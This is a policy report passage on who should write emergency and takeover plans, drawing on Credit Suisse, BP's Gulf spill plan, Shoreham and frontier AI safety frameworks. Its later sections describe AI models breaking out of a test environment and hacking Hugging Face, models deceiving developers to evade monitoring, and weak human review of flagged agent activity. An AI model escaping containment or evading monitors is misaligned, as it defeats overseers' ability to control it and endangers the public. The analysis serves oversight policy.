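The inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's directors and executives for the crisis and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused it (Parliamentary Investigation Committee, 2024). It also judged that FINMA's November exercise had helped make a restructuring realistic. However, several of its criticisms concern problems that a plan's author could not fix alone.

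Most of the options, including resolution, needed the public liquidity backstop. The Financial Stability Board had recommended one in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank had wanted it in place by 2018. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, settled its main features only in the spring of 2022 and had to adopt it by emergency decree on March 16, 2023. Credit Suisse had not prepared enough collateral to borrow more from the central bank, which had no power to make it prepare enough.

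The Federal Council also knew little about the preparations. Ueli Maurer, finance minister until the end of 2022, briefed colleagues orally because he feared leaks. He told Keller-Sutter, who took over in January, that the bank's situation was stable. The Council received its first documents on February 1, and these were rather general. Maurer and the central bank's chairman also didn't tell FINMA about all of their informal meetings with the chairmen of the two banks. FINMA may therefore have been writing the resolution plan without knowing about all the work on a sale.

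FINMA had contributed to one of the problems. In 2017 it allowed the parent bank to report its capital in a way that softened the effect of a coming accounting change. Without this concession, the parent's capital ratio would have been about 5 percent by the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. The inquiry concluded that the concession had obscured the parent's condition. An authority that writes the plan can, like a firm, have its own past decisions to protect.

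### Authorship and the Swiss reforms

The authorities set aside both FINMA's plan and the bank's emergency plan in the same weekend, so the case cannot show whether firms or authorities write better plans. It does suggest that an authority won't necessarily use a plan just because it wrote it. FINMA could order a resolution alone, but the central bank and the government controlled the money that would have kept the bank open. If a government agency wrote the takeover plan for an AI developer, ministers might likewise control the powers needed to carry it out and prefer another course.

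Part of Switzerland's response would require its remaining global bank to do more of the planning. The *Federal Council report on banking stability* (2024) was the basis for the reforms. Homburger explains that the government wants such a bank to prepare a resolution plan for its parent bank, showing how the parent could be wound down over one to two years. FINMA would review the plan and, if the bank did not fix its defects, could order structural changes such as separating the investment bank. The bank's information advantage helps most in drafting the plan, and FINMA would gain powers it lacked over Credit Suisse.

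The inquiry also found that emergency planning focused too much on Switzerland, and it recommended that resolution plans take more account of a global bank's international links, as finews.asia's *The PUK's Recommendations* reports. In December 2024 the government replied that the inquiry had largely confirmed the government's own proposals, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council issues opinion on report of Parliamentary Investigation Committee* (2024). In June 2025 the government settled the outlines of the new laws. FX News Group's *Swiss Federal Council draws lessons from Credit Suisse crisis* (2025) lists stricter capital rules for banks with foreign subsidiaries, further requirements on recovery and resolution, and more powers for FINMA, with consultations to begin that autumn.

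FINMA has suspended its annual approval of UBS's recovery and emergency plans because absorbing Credit Suisse created new obstacles to resolution, according to FX News Group's *UBS’s recovery and emergency plans to be revised*. FINMA also wants the law to provide more options for a crisis, which will not include a takeover by another large Swiss bank.

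## Oil spill and nuclear emergency plans: operators and governments as authors

A bank's resolution plan is written for the bank's financial collapse, but a government might have to take control of a solvent, profitable AI developer because of what its technology is doing. Oil spills and nuclear accidents are closer to that situation because the danger comes from the well or the reactor. BP had plenty of money when its well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010.

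Under American law, an offshore oil company writes the spill plan for its own wells, and a federal agency approves it. For a nuclear plant, the operator writes the plan for the site, and state and local governments write the plans for the surrounding area.

### BP's plan for the Gulf

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) was 582 pages long and covered the company's facilities across the Gulf. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*, a review of responders' preparedness, a Houston consulting firm wrote the plan under contract. BP supplied the estimate of the largest possible spill, and its engineers and crisis managers reviewed the draft. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that then regulated offshore drilling, approved it.

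Federal rules required BP to explain how it would respond to the worst spill its facilities could cause. BP described three such cases, with the following figures in barrels.

| Worst case | Oil spilled | Recovery capacity per day | Temporary storage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broken pipeline | 28,033 | 81,877 | 97,864 |
| Thunder Horse production platform | 177,400 | 339,207 | 278,030 |
| Blowout of an exploratory well | 250,000 per day | 491,721 | 299,066 |

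In each of the three cases, the skimming vessels BP could call on would, on paper, collect oil much faster than it spilled. In the blowout case, however, vessels working at the stated rate would fill their storage in about 15 hours. BP also matched its equipment to an "initial spill" of 250,000 barrels, although the well would release that much every day and the rules called for planning for a 30-day blowout. BP describes nearly the same response in all three cases, whether the oil comes from a broken pipe or an uncontrolled well.

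Some of the errors were much easier to spot. AP's *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* reported that the plan named Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005, as a wildlife expert. The plan also listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives near the Gulf, and gave wrong telephone numbers for several specialists.

Other oil companies' plans had the same problems. A newspaper report excerpted by SEJ, the Society of Environmental Journalists, says one small Texas subcontractor wrote the plans for five large oil companies. Three of the plans named Lutz, and four discussed protecting walruses.

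These mistakes probably did little harm in themselves, but they weaken the case for letting a firm write its own plan. BP's engineers knew a lot about the company's wells, yet much of the plan seems to have been standard text that a contractor could sell to any company in the Gulf.

### What responders recovered

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well, killed 11 workers. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* estimates that the well then leaked 53,000 to 62,000 barrels of oil a day. It released about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, until responders capped it on July 15.

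The daily flow was less than a quarter of the worst case in BP's plan and about an eighth of the plan's daily recovery capacity. But crews collected only about 34.7 million gallons of liquid at the surface, and much of that was water. Even if all of it had been oil, they would have averaged about 9,500 barrels a day, or 2 percent of that capacity.

Part of the gap is excusable because skimmers can collect only the oil that is present, and the U.S. Coast Guard notes that a five-mile safety zone around the crowded well site kept them out of the area. But the oil overwhelmed the response even though responders used far more equipment than BP had under contract, including vessels from abroad. An inquiry that President Obama ordered, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, concluded in January 2011 that the response capacity described in the industry's plans "did not exist".

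BP was even less prepared to stop the leak. Its exploration plan for the area named only one method, drilling a relief well, which would take months. BP invented other methods during the spill, and the National Commission thought earlier preparation would have helped.

### Why approval did not catch the faults

MMS did review the plan. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the agency checked that every required part was present, then looked more closely at the most important parts, including the worst case. Coast Guard reviewers later agreed that BP's arrangements complied with the regulations and, from a planning standpoint, should have been adequate to contain the oil. A more careful reader at MMS might have removed the references to walruses but would probably still have approved the recovery capacity, because the rules let companies count equipment without showing how much oil it could collect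 at sea.

The National Commission found that hardly anyone else had a chance to object. Only MMS had to approve a company's plan, and it did not circulate the plans to other federal agencies for comment. It sent only a few of the Gulf plans to its own environmental office for detailed review. The public could not comment on a plan before approval or read it afterwards. Reporters noticed the dead professor's name in the plan within two months of the explosion, so publishing the plan would probably have exposed at least the careless mistakes earlier.

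The Coast Guard, which would direct the response to a spill, could comment on any plan under an agreement with MMS. It had not commented on BP's, and its own review found evidence that its Gulf staff had not recently examined any company's plan. Some people in senior posts during the response had never seen BP's plan. Similarly, the FDIC staff who had to sell Silicon Valley Bank first saw its plan a day before the bank failed.

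MMS was also checking work that rested on its own analysis, and an approver is unlikely to notice its own mistakes. BP used an MMS computer model to predict where spilled oil would reach land, and the National Commission found that any gaps in MMS's risk analyses carried over into other agencies' environmental reviews.

### The government's own spill plans

The government had emergency plans too. Committees led by the Coast Guard write one for each stretch of coast. According to the Coast Guard, the plans for the Gulf did not address the worst spill an offshore well could cause, and none contained a complete and workable plan for protecting wildlife and sensitive areas. BP had described a spill several times larger than the one that occurred, but nothing connected its plan to the government's. Many local officials didn't know the regional plan existed.

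Partly because of this lack of involvement, some state and local politicians set up competing structures and demanded measures of their own during the spill. They were used to hurricanes, in which the federal government supports them but does not control the response. Louisiana wanted offshore sandbanks to block the oil, and the federal government agreed to have BP pay for them. Workers had finished about 6 percent of the project when the well was capped. The National Commission found no estimate that the banks had trapped much more than 1,000 barrels, and it considered them the most expensive measure of the response.

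The government also depended on BP to carry out the work. *BP's Role*, a National Commission text in IADC's archive, explains that the government normally supervises while the responsible company does the work and pays for it. Most government responders had a counterpart at BP, and a BP employee sometimes supervised Coast Guard staff.

The public expected officials to take charge, but neither the Minerals Management Service (MMS) nor the Coast Guard had enough expertise to supervise BP's attempts to close the well. They could supervise BP only after the Energy Secretary's science team, the U.S. Geological Survey and the national laboratories joined them. Officials then made BP plan for what might go wrong and justify its choices. Experts from other oil companies helped, which raised unresolved questions about conflicts of interest and trade secrets. A government that took control of an AI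 developer might face the same questions, because many of the people able to advise it would work for the developer's competitors.

### What changed after the spill

MMS's successor soon told offshore operators to show they had access to equipment that could promptly contain a blowout, including on the seabed. The Interior Department later divided the agency's work, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over reviewing spill plans. BSEE's *NTL 2012-N06* (2012), a notice to operators, explained that the bureau would weigh factors including recovery capacity to judge whether a company's strategy could contain and recover as much of the worst-case spill as practicable. It also encouraged companies to plan new techniques for spills that continue at a high rate.

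The National Commission had gone further, asking that the Coast Guard and two environmental agencies also approve the plans, that the public have a chance to comment, and that the Interior Department verify that operators could do what they promised. It did not propose taking the drafting away from the companies. It wanted to fix bad company-written plans through better review, which the early American living wills also needed.

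### Nuclear plants: two plans and a joint exercise

The American system for nuclear plants took shape after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In November 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the joint criteria they use to judge emergency plans against 16 standards. The standards cover matters such as who is responsible for what, how the plant classifies an emergency and how it warns the authorities.

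The company that holds a nuclear plant's license writes the on-site plan, which covers how its staff would recognize an accident, bring the reactor under control and notify officials. State and local governments normally write the off-site plan, which covers warning residents, evacuating or sheltering them and testing for radiation. In a 1985 decision, the NRC described two planning zones. One extends 10 miles from the plant and covers the area where people might be exposed to a radioactive cloud. The other extends about 50 miles and covers the area where food and water might become contaminated.

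The NRC evaluates the operator's plan. FEMA reviews the off-site plans and reports to the NRC, which decides on the license.

Under this arrangement, each body writes the part of the plan that it would have to carry out. The operator knows the reactor best, but the power to order an evacuation belongs to a governor, who cannot tell whether the reactor core is melting. The two plans therefore have to agree on how the operator will tell officials what is happening and recommend what to do.

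Every two years, each plant's operator and the surrounding governments test that connection in a full-scale exercise that simulates an accident. NRC's *Exercise Schedules* explains that FEMA grades these exercises, which evaluate preparedness on and off the site. NRC staff usually take part in four of them a year, so the regulator also gets some practice. The FDIC, by contrast, had not held its planned bridge-bank simulation by the time Silicon Valley Bank failed.

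Under FEMA's rules, the state must correct the weaknesses that an exercise reveals. It may have to amend its plan or hold a remedial exercise, which repeats the parts that went badly. A FEMA regional official then certifies that the state has made the corrections.

The operator pays for much of this. FEMA's *44 CFR Part 353* charges the license holder for FEMA's work on off-site plans and exercises, on the grounds that the license holder ultimately benefits. The operator therefore pays for a test it does not grade, whereas banks in the EU's banking union run most of their own resolvability tests.

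The exercises are limited because the NRC publishes a projected schedule, so nobody is surprised, and because residents do not evacuate. No accident at an American plant since 1980 has put a full off-site plan to use. A good grade is fairly strong evidence that the control room and the county can communicate, but weak evidence of how frightened residents would behave. Still, an exercise can reveal that an organization named in the plan is unable or unwilling to do its part, which a reviewer might miss on paper.

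### Shoreham: a plan without the county

This happened at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), needed an off-site plan to get an operating license, and Suffolk County, where the plant stood, was the natural author. The county began work on a plan in March 1982 but concluded that no plan could protect residents, given the plant's location and conditions on Long Island. It then refused to participate further and told the NRC that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". New York State later refused to participate as well.

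LILCO tried to persuade the county to resume joint planning and offered it the work its own staff and consultants had done. When that failed, the company wrote the off-site plan itself and assigned its employees jobs that police and county officials would normally do, such as directing traffic.

Some NRC commissioners doubted such a plan from the start, telling a Senate subcommittee in April 1983 that adequate off-site preparedness would be very difficult without state or local participation. The state, the county and the town of Southampton asked a court to rule that LILCO had no legal authority to carry out its plan. LILCO replied that federal law overrode any state law that made its plan less effective.

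This dispute arose because LILCO's plan depended on powers that belonged to somebody else, and it had little to do with the quality of the writing. A utility can describe an evacuation in detail and train hundreds of employees for it, but drivers don't have to obey those employees when they direct traffic. The problem with BP's plan was different, because it promised equipment that could not do the job.

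A takeover plan written by an AI developer could have the same defect. The developer could describe how to shut down its models, but it could not commit a ministry to pay for running them or the police to secure a data center.

### The exercise and the courts

The NRC also required a test of the plan. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a memo by the White House lawyer John Roberts (1986), notes that local officials typically take part in these exercises, but Suffolk County strongly opposed the plant and refused. The county also made it a crime to simulate the roles of state or county officials in the test. FEMA had scheduled the exercise for February 13, 1986, and the federal agencies said their own employees would play the missing officials.

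That arrangement could show whether LILCO's staff knew their jobs, but not whether the real county police would help, which was the main uncertainty.

The county was legally entitled to refuse to take part. In March 1987, a federal appeals court held that federal nuclear law did not override the county's resolutions against participating, because LILCO could still apply for a license (summarized in Environmental Law Reporter, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk*, 1987).

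Supporters of the plant argued that the refusal would not matter in a real accident, because officials would try to protect residents and would follow LILCO's plan, the only one available. The county denied that it would ever follow the plan. The supporters were probably right that the police would try to help, but officers who had never practiced the plan would have to improvise, which the joint exercises are meant to prevent.

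The NRC eventually accepted much of the supporters' argument. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's off-site plan on the assumption that officials would do their best in an emergency. Podolak, Sanders and colleagues (1988) then wrote guidance for the NRC and FEMA for judging utility plans when state or local governments decline to take part.

### How Shoreham closed

The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989. About six weeks earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, LILCO had made a deal with New York to transfer the plant to a state agency for one dollar. LILCO had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially. The state surrendered the license and dismantled the reactor at an estimated cost of nearly $1 billion.

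The Union of Concerned Scientists, which is often critical of the nuclear industry, attributes the outcome largely to concerns about emergency planning. That seems right, although the NRC did not reject the plant in the end. The governments' refusal delayed the license for years, and in that time the state was able to negotiate the plant's closure.

Suffolk County, like FINMA in the Credit Suisse case, had its own interests. The county may have believed that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely, but it also opposed the plant, and refusing to plan was its best way to stop it.

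A state's refusal to write an emergency plan did not always keep a nuclear plant from opening. Massachusetts declined to plan for its towns near the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, so the utility wrote a plan for them. That plan was good enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license Seabrook in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation that year. No accident has tested whether Massachusetts officials would have followed the utility's plan.

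## The safety and emergency plans AI developers write now

Frontier AI developers already write plans for dangerous events, as oil companies and nuclear operators do. The usual document is a frontier safety framework, in which a company explains which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. California, New York and the European Union have rules about these frameworks.

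A developer writes its framework on the assumption that it will stay in charge, so the framework is closer to a bank's recovery plan than to a resolution plan. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to plan for officials taking control.

### The three sets of rules

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a framework from any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risks of models the company uses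 internally.

The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of those internal risks, every three months unless it picks another reasonable schedule. Officials could therefore learn about a model the public has never seen, though only as the developer describes it.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law word for word, but New York requires the framework to describe each subject "in detail". It also puts a new office within the state department that regulates banks in charge.

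Large developers must file a statement with this office naming three people officials can contact and, if the company is private, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. They also pay a share of the office's costs. The office can adopt further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, so New York might be able to ask for facts that would help in a takeover without passing another law.

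In the EU, the AI Act sets binding duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. They may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared in July 2025.

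The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has each company write a framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. The framework must explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the company's decisions to go ahead with a model. It must also identify who in the company holds the four responsibilities listed in the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

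| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Author | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Approver | None | None | None, but the AI Office can order corrective measures |
| Emergency content | How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | The same, in detail | What the developer does when a risk becomes unacceptable, including withdrawing a model |
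| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Publication | Whole framework, with redactions | Whole framework, with redactions | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

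Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around publishing safety frameworks.

The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough for California to require a framework from it. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover €300 million.

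### What counts as an emergency

California requires developers to report an event only if it is a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, a term the law uses for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

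A thief could therefore copy a developer's most capable model, and the company might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. An official deciding whether to take control would need to act when the theft happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That reading of the definition is plausible, because an intrusion can be serious without injuring anyone or causing a billion dollars of damage.

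Europe's officials had no early warning either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. But the duty to report depends on how the AI Act defines a serious incident, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the scope of that duty as uncertain.

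The Institute thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

A report filed within the fifteen-day deadline may still come too late for an official who has to act. In that time, a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm, and the company could decide how to describe what happened.

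### Nobody has to approve a framework

No official in California or New York can reject a developer's framework the way the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can reject a bank's plan. Attorneys general can sue a developer that publishes nothing, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. They have much weaker grounds to sue over a framework that is honest but useless.

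Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the California law. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, detailed rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. They also conclude that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

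An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state returned to auditing in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognized system for auditing AI, including independent verification organizations. Auditors could check whether a company follows its framework, but they are unlikely to notice that the framework has no chapter on a takeover, because nobody requires one.

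The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU can therefore put pressure on a company with a weak framework even though it does not formally approve the document.

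*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 people when its powers under the Act began. The Federal Reserve had 144 staff assessing bank plans in 2015. There are far fewer frontier developers than large banks, but regulators had already supervised banks for generations.

### Compared with a bank's living will

The table compares what the American rules ask of a large bank with what the three sets of AI rules ask of a developer.

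| Subject | Large bank's living will | AI developer's required documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vital services | List of critical operations, which regulators can extend | No list of services or customers that depend on a model |
| Owners | Full description | Owners of 5 percent or more of a private company (New York) |
| Contracts and suppliers | Description of contracts, major trading partners and guarantees | Nothing specific |
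| Trigger | Levels of capital and cash at which managers must decide | Dangerous capabilities, at thresholds the developer sets |
| Steps to take | Actions for the parent and each important subsidiary | Safeguards and incident response |
| Money | Estimate of what each subsidiary would need | Nothing |
| People | Managers who would carry out the strategy | Three contacts (New York); holders of four risk responsibilities (EU) |
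| Review | Two agencies, which can reject the plan | No approval |
| Public access | Short public section | Framework or summary |

The required documents would be of some help to an official who arrived at a developer's headquarters with legal power to run its systems and a warning that one model is dangerous. The official might learn from the developer's risk assessments what the model can do and which safeguards the company has already tried. The developer's framework would show what the company regards as too dangerous, making it harder for managers to argue that the official was overreacting. If the company had submitted summaries about internal use, the official might also know about more capable models that it had not released.

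The contact list would help with the first phone call, although the Act describes the contacts as people who receive inquiries, and they may be lawyers. The EU's list of responsibilities would probably identify someone more senior. Other items would be almost useless that night, such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and whether it produces text, images or sound, all of which California's transparency reports must give.

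By Saturday morning the official would need to know how many copies of the weights exist, which data centers hold them, and who can delete or move them. The rules require the company to describe how it secures its weights but not to list where they are. The official would also need to know which hospitals, banks or government offices rely on the model, how long they could manage without it, and whether an older model could replace it.

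Many developers rent some of their computers, and their contracts might let the cloud company end the service if the developer came under new control. A similar forgotten clause stopped the bank's payments in the example at the beginning of this report. A bank that has to describe its contracts has some chance of finding such a clause, but AI developers have no comparable duty.

Frameworks have an advantage over the plans of Silicon Valley Bank and BP, which emergency staff had often never seen. Anyone can read a published framework before a crisis, including the officials who might have to act and outsiders who could spot mistakes. But a public document should not include the location of model weights or the names of everyone who can access them. California law lets companies redact such details and requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years, but it does not specify how an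 official would get that text in an emergency. A takeover plan would probably need a confidential part that the government holds before an emergency begins.

Unlike a bank's living will, a developer's framework is also binding, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine in both states. This makes the promises more meaningful, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. For example, a developer can avoid almost any violation by committing to an "appropriate and timely response" instead of to shutting down a model within an hour.

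### What developers know that governments do not

A takeover would depend heavily on facts about a developer's internal systems. The clearest recent evidence about those systems comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models. The paper examines how far developers have handed their own research over to AI agents.

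They divide the research into three parts. The first is doing the work, such as writing code and preparing training data. AI agents write more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In August 2026, the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor.

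Software now also does most of the reviewing of this work. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. The software flags only one or two records in every thousand, so people review roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer.

People still make most of the important decisions, including whether to train or release a model. But Anthropic classifies 26 percent of its AI research and development as led by AI, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. In AI-led work, an agent completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.

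These figures matter for a takeover because the company may depend on the dangerous model to operate. Officials might order a developer to immediately stop using an internal model that writes most of its code and monitors its other agents. Switching off the model would also stop the monitoring. The company may have an older model ready as a substitute, or its engineers may need days to set one up. Its managers could find out which is true by asking a few people, but none of the required documents has to include this information.

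Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue that government containment protocols might fail if they ignore how much of the research AI agents run. In their example of how slowly people can respond, an incident produces 5,000 flags, and reviewers who continue to handle 50 a week need almost two years to get through them. The company could surely work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear how much faster.

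Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves, so governments can read them too. But companies publish such figures voluntarily, irregularly and with their own measures, which makes it hard to compare two developers or follow one over time. The reports that accompany new models describe each model at its release, but not how the company organizes its research. Apollo has some interest in this argument because it does the kind of outside testing it recommends, but the gaps are easy to see in the companies' own reports.

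Outsiders have also misjudged how much computing power developers use to train their models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Anthropic had trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

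California and New York treat a model as a frontier model starting at that number. If Kaplan counts operations as these laws do, including later rounds of training, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside the definition. The laws would then not require Anthropic's framework to cover them, although the company could choose to include them. Legislators had picked a threshold that only developers could measure accurately, and it apparently excluded some of the models they meant to cover. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest rules at a tenth of the California and New York threshold, so it probably covers more of these models.

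By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, and the training figures suggest that they often cannot.

Expertise is also concentrated in the companies. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, though one went to the California Office of Emergency Services. A government writing its own takeover plan would be hiring from the same small group as the companies the plan covers.

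### Self-interest and its limits

Developers can change their own commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the change. The clause may be sensible, because a careful company doesn't make anyone safer if it loses all its customers to a careless one. But it also makes OpenAI's commitments depend partly on how its competitors behave.

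SB 53 lets developers make such changes without permission. A developer that makes a material change must publish and justify the new framework within 30 days. Because the science moves quickly, some changes are necessary, which is why the law requires an annual review. But in an emergency, a company could loosen a rule that would have forced it to stop using a model, and explain the change only weeks later. A bank can also revise its plan, but regulators then decide whether the new version is acceptable.

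Companies also influence how closely others examine them. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment of a developer so far. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through. Security may have justified the redactions, but it is harder to see why the total computing power used for safety would be too sensitive for an assessor to check.

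In September 2026, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, executives of the leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal policy that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. In October, Axios reported that AI companies had been rehearsing for a public backlash. These rehearsals suggest that developers can plan for a crisis that threatens the company, as banks do in their recovery plans.

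However, OpenAI has disclosed some incidents that reflect poorly on it. It publicly confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, although California's law apparently did not require a report. It also said that in another incident, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Including that last figure suggests that OpenAI was not concerned only with its image.

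Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, and that it did not extensively evaluate the human part of its review process. Its figure of 50 human reviews a week is also unflattering. Kaplan's statement about computing power is more ambiguous. It corrected a mistake that made Anthropic's models look more expensive to train, but it also revealed that the laws may not cover them.

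These disclosures show that developers will sometimes publish embarrassing facts about their models. They are weaker evidence that a developer would write a good plan for losing control of its business. Admitting a monitoring failure can earn a company trust and help it recruit researchers who care about safety. A company gains much less from listing the employees, passwords and contracts that officials would need to run it without its managers.

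The companies also chose what to disclose and when. An official planning a takeover would need the same up-to-date facts from every developer, including facts that reflect badly on the developer.

### Proposals for a takeover or wind-down plan

There appears to be no public proposal that would require an AI developer to file a plan for its own takeover or wind-down, as a large bank does in its living will, though several proposals come close.

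One was SB 1047, an earlier California bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to completely shut down every copy they controlled and any training in progress. Developers would also have had to describe in their safety protocols when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener said the veto had been a mistake, according to Pho.

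This shutdown plan would have covered some of what an official would need to know in a takeover, such as who can stop a model and what else would stop with it. But the company would have written the conditions for a shutdown and carried it out. The bill did not require a plan for officials to run the systems, or for what would happen to the staff and the model weights afterwards.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a federal bill, would have the government rather than the developer write the plans, as the resolution authority does in the EU. Pistillo and colleagues note that the bill would create a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and use the results to recommend containment protocols and contingency plans. Other bills would let federal officials issue emergency or shutdown orders, which is different from having a plan to carry them out.

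Apollo itself proposes that a federal center for AI standards set up a task force to decide what developers must report about their use of AI agents. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or shutting down agents. They would also report how much computing power the agents can use at their own discretion, and how long people take to deal with a problem after the software flags it.

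The proposal also includes tests in which a tester would plant a flaw, such as a hidden weakness in a piece of code, to see whether the monitoring software or a human reviewer caught it. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. An official could use the results to judge how far to trust the company's own controls during a takeover, and they would be much stronger evidence than a written assurance from the company.

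The proposal resembles the FDIC's June 2026 plan for insured banks in that the firm would supply facts and demonstrate a capability but would not write the strategy. Apollo designed the measures to show how much control people have over AI research, so they leave out much that a takeover plan would need to cover, including customers, cash and contracts.

Some American proposals deal with a financial collapse instead. They include Vanderbilt University's *After the AI Crash*, a proposal from the think tank New Consensus and a resolution by Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters. Of the three situations that could lead to a takeover, a financial collapse is the closest to a bank's failure.

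Treating the developer like a failed bank could be dangerous if the government intervened because of the model itself. In a bankruptcy, creditors would normally want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, and a quick sale might also be the best way to keep customers' services running. But a government that stepped in because the model could help someone build a biological weapon might want to prevent any sale and keep the weights offline. Managers of a profitable company would also have strong reasons to challenge the takeover in court, whereas managers of an insolvent one may welcome a public administrator who can pay the staff.

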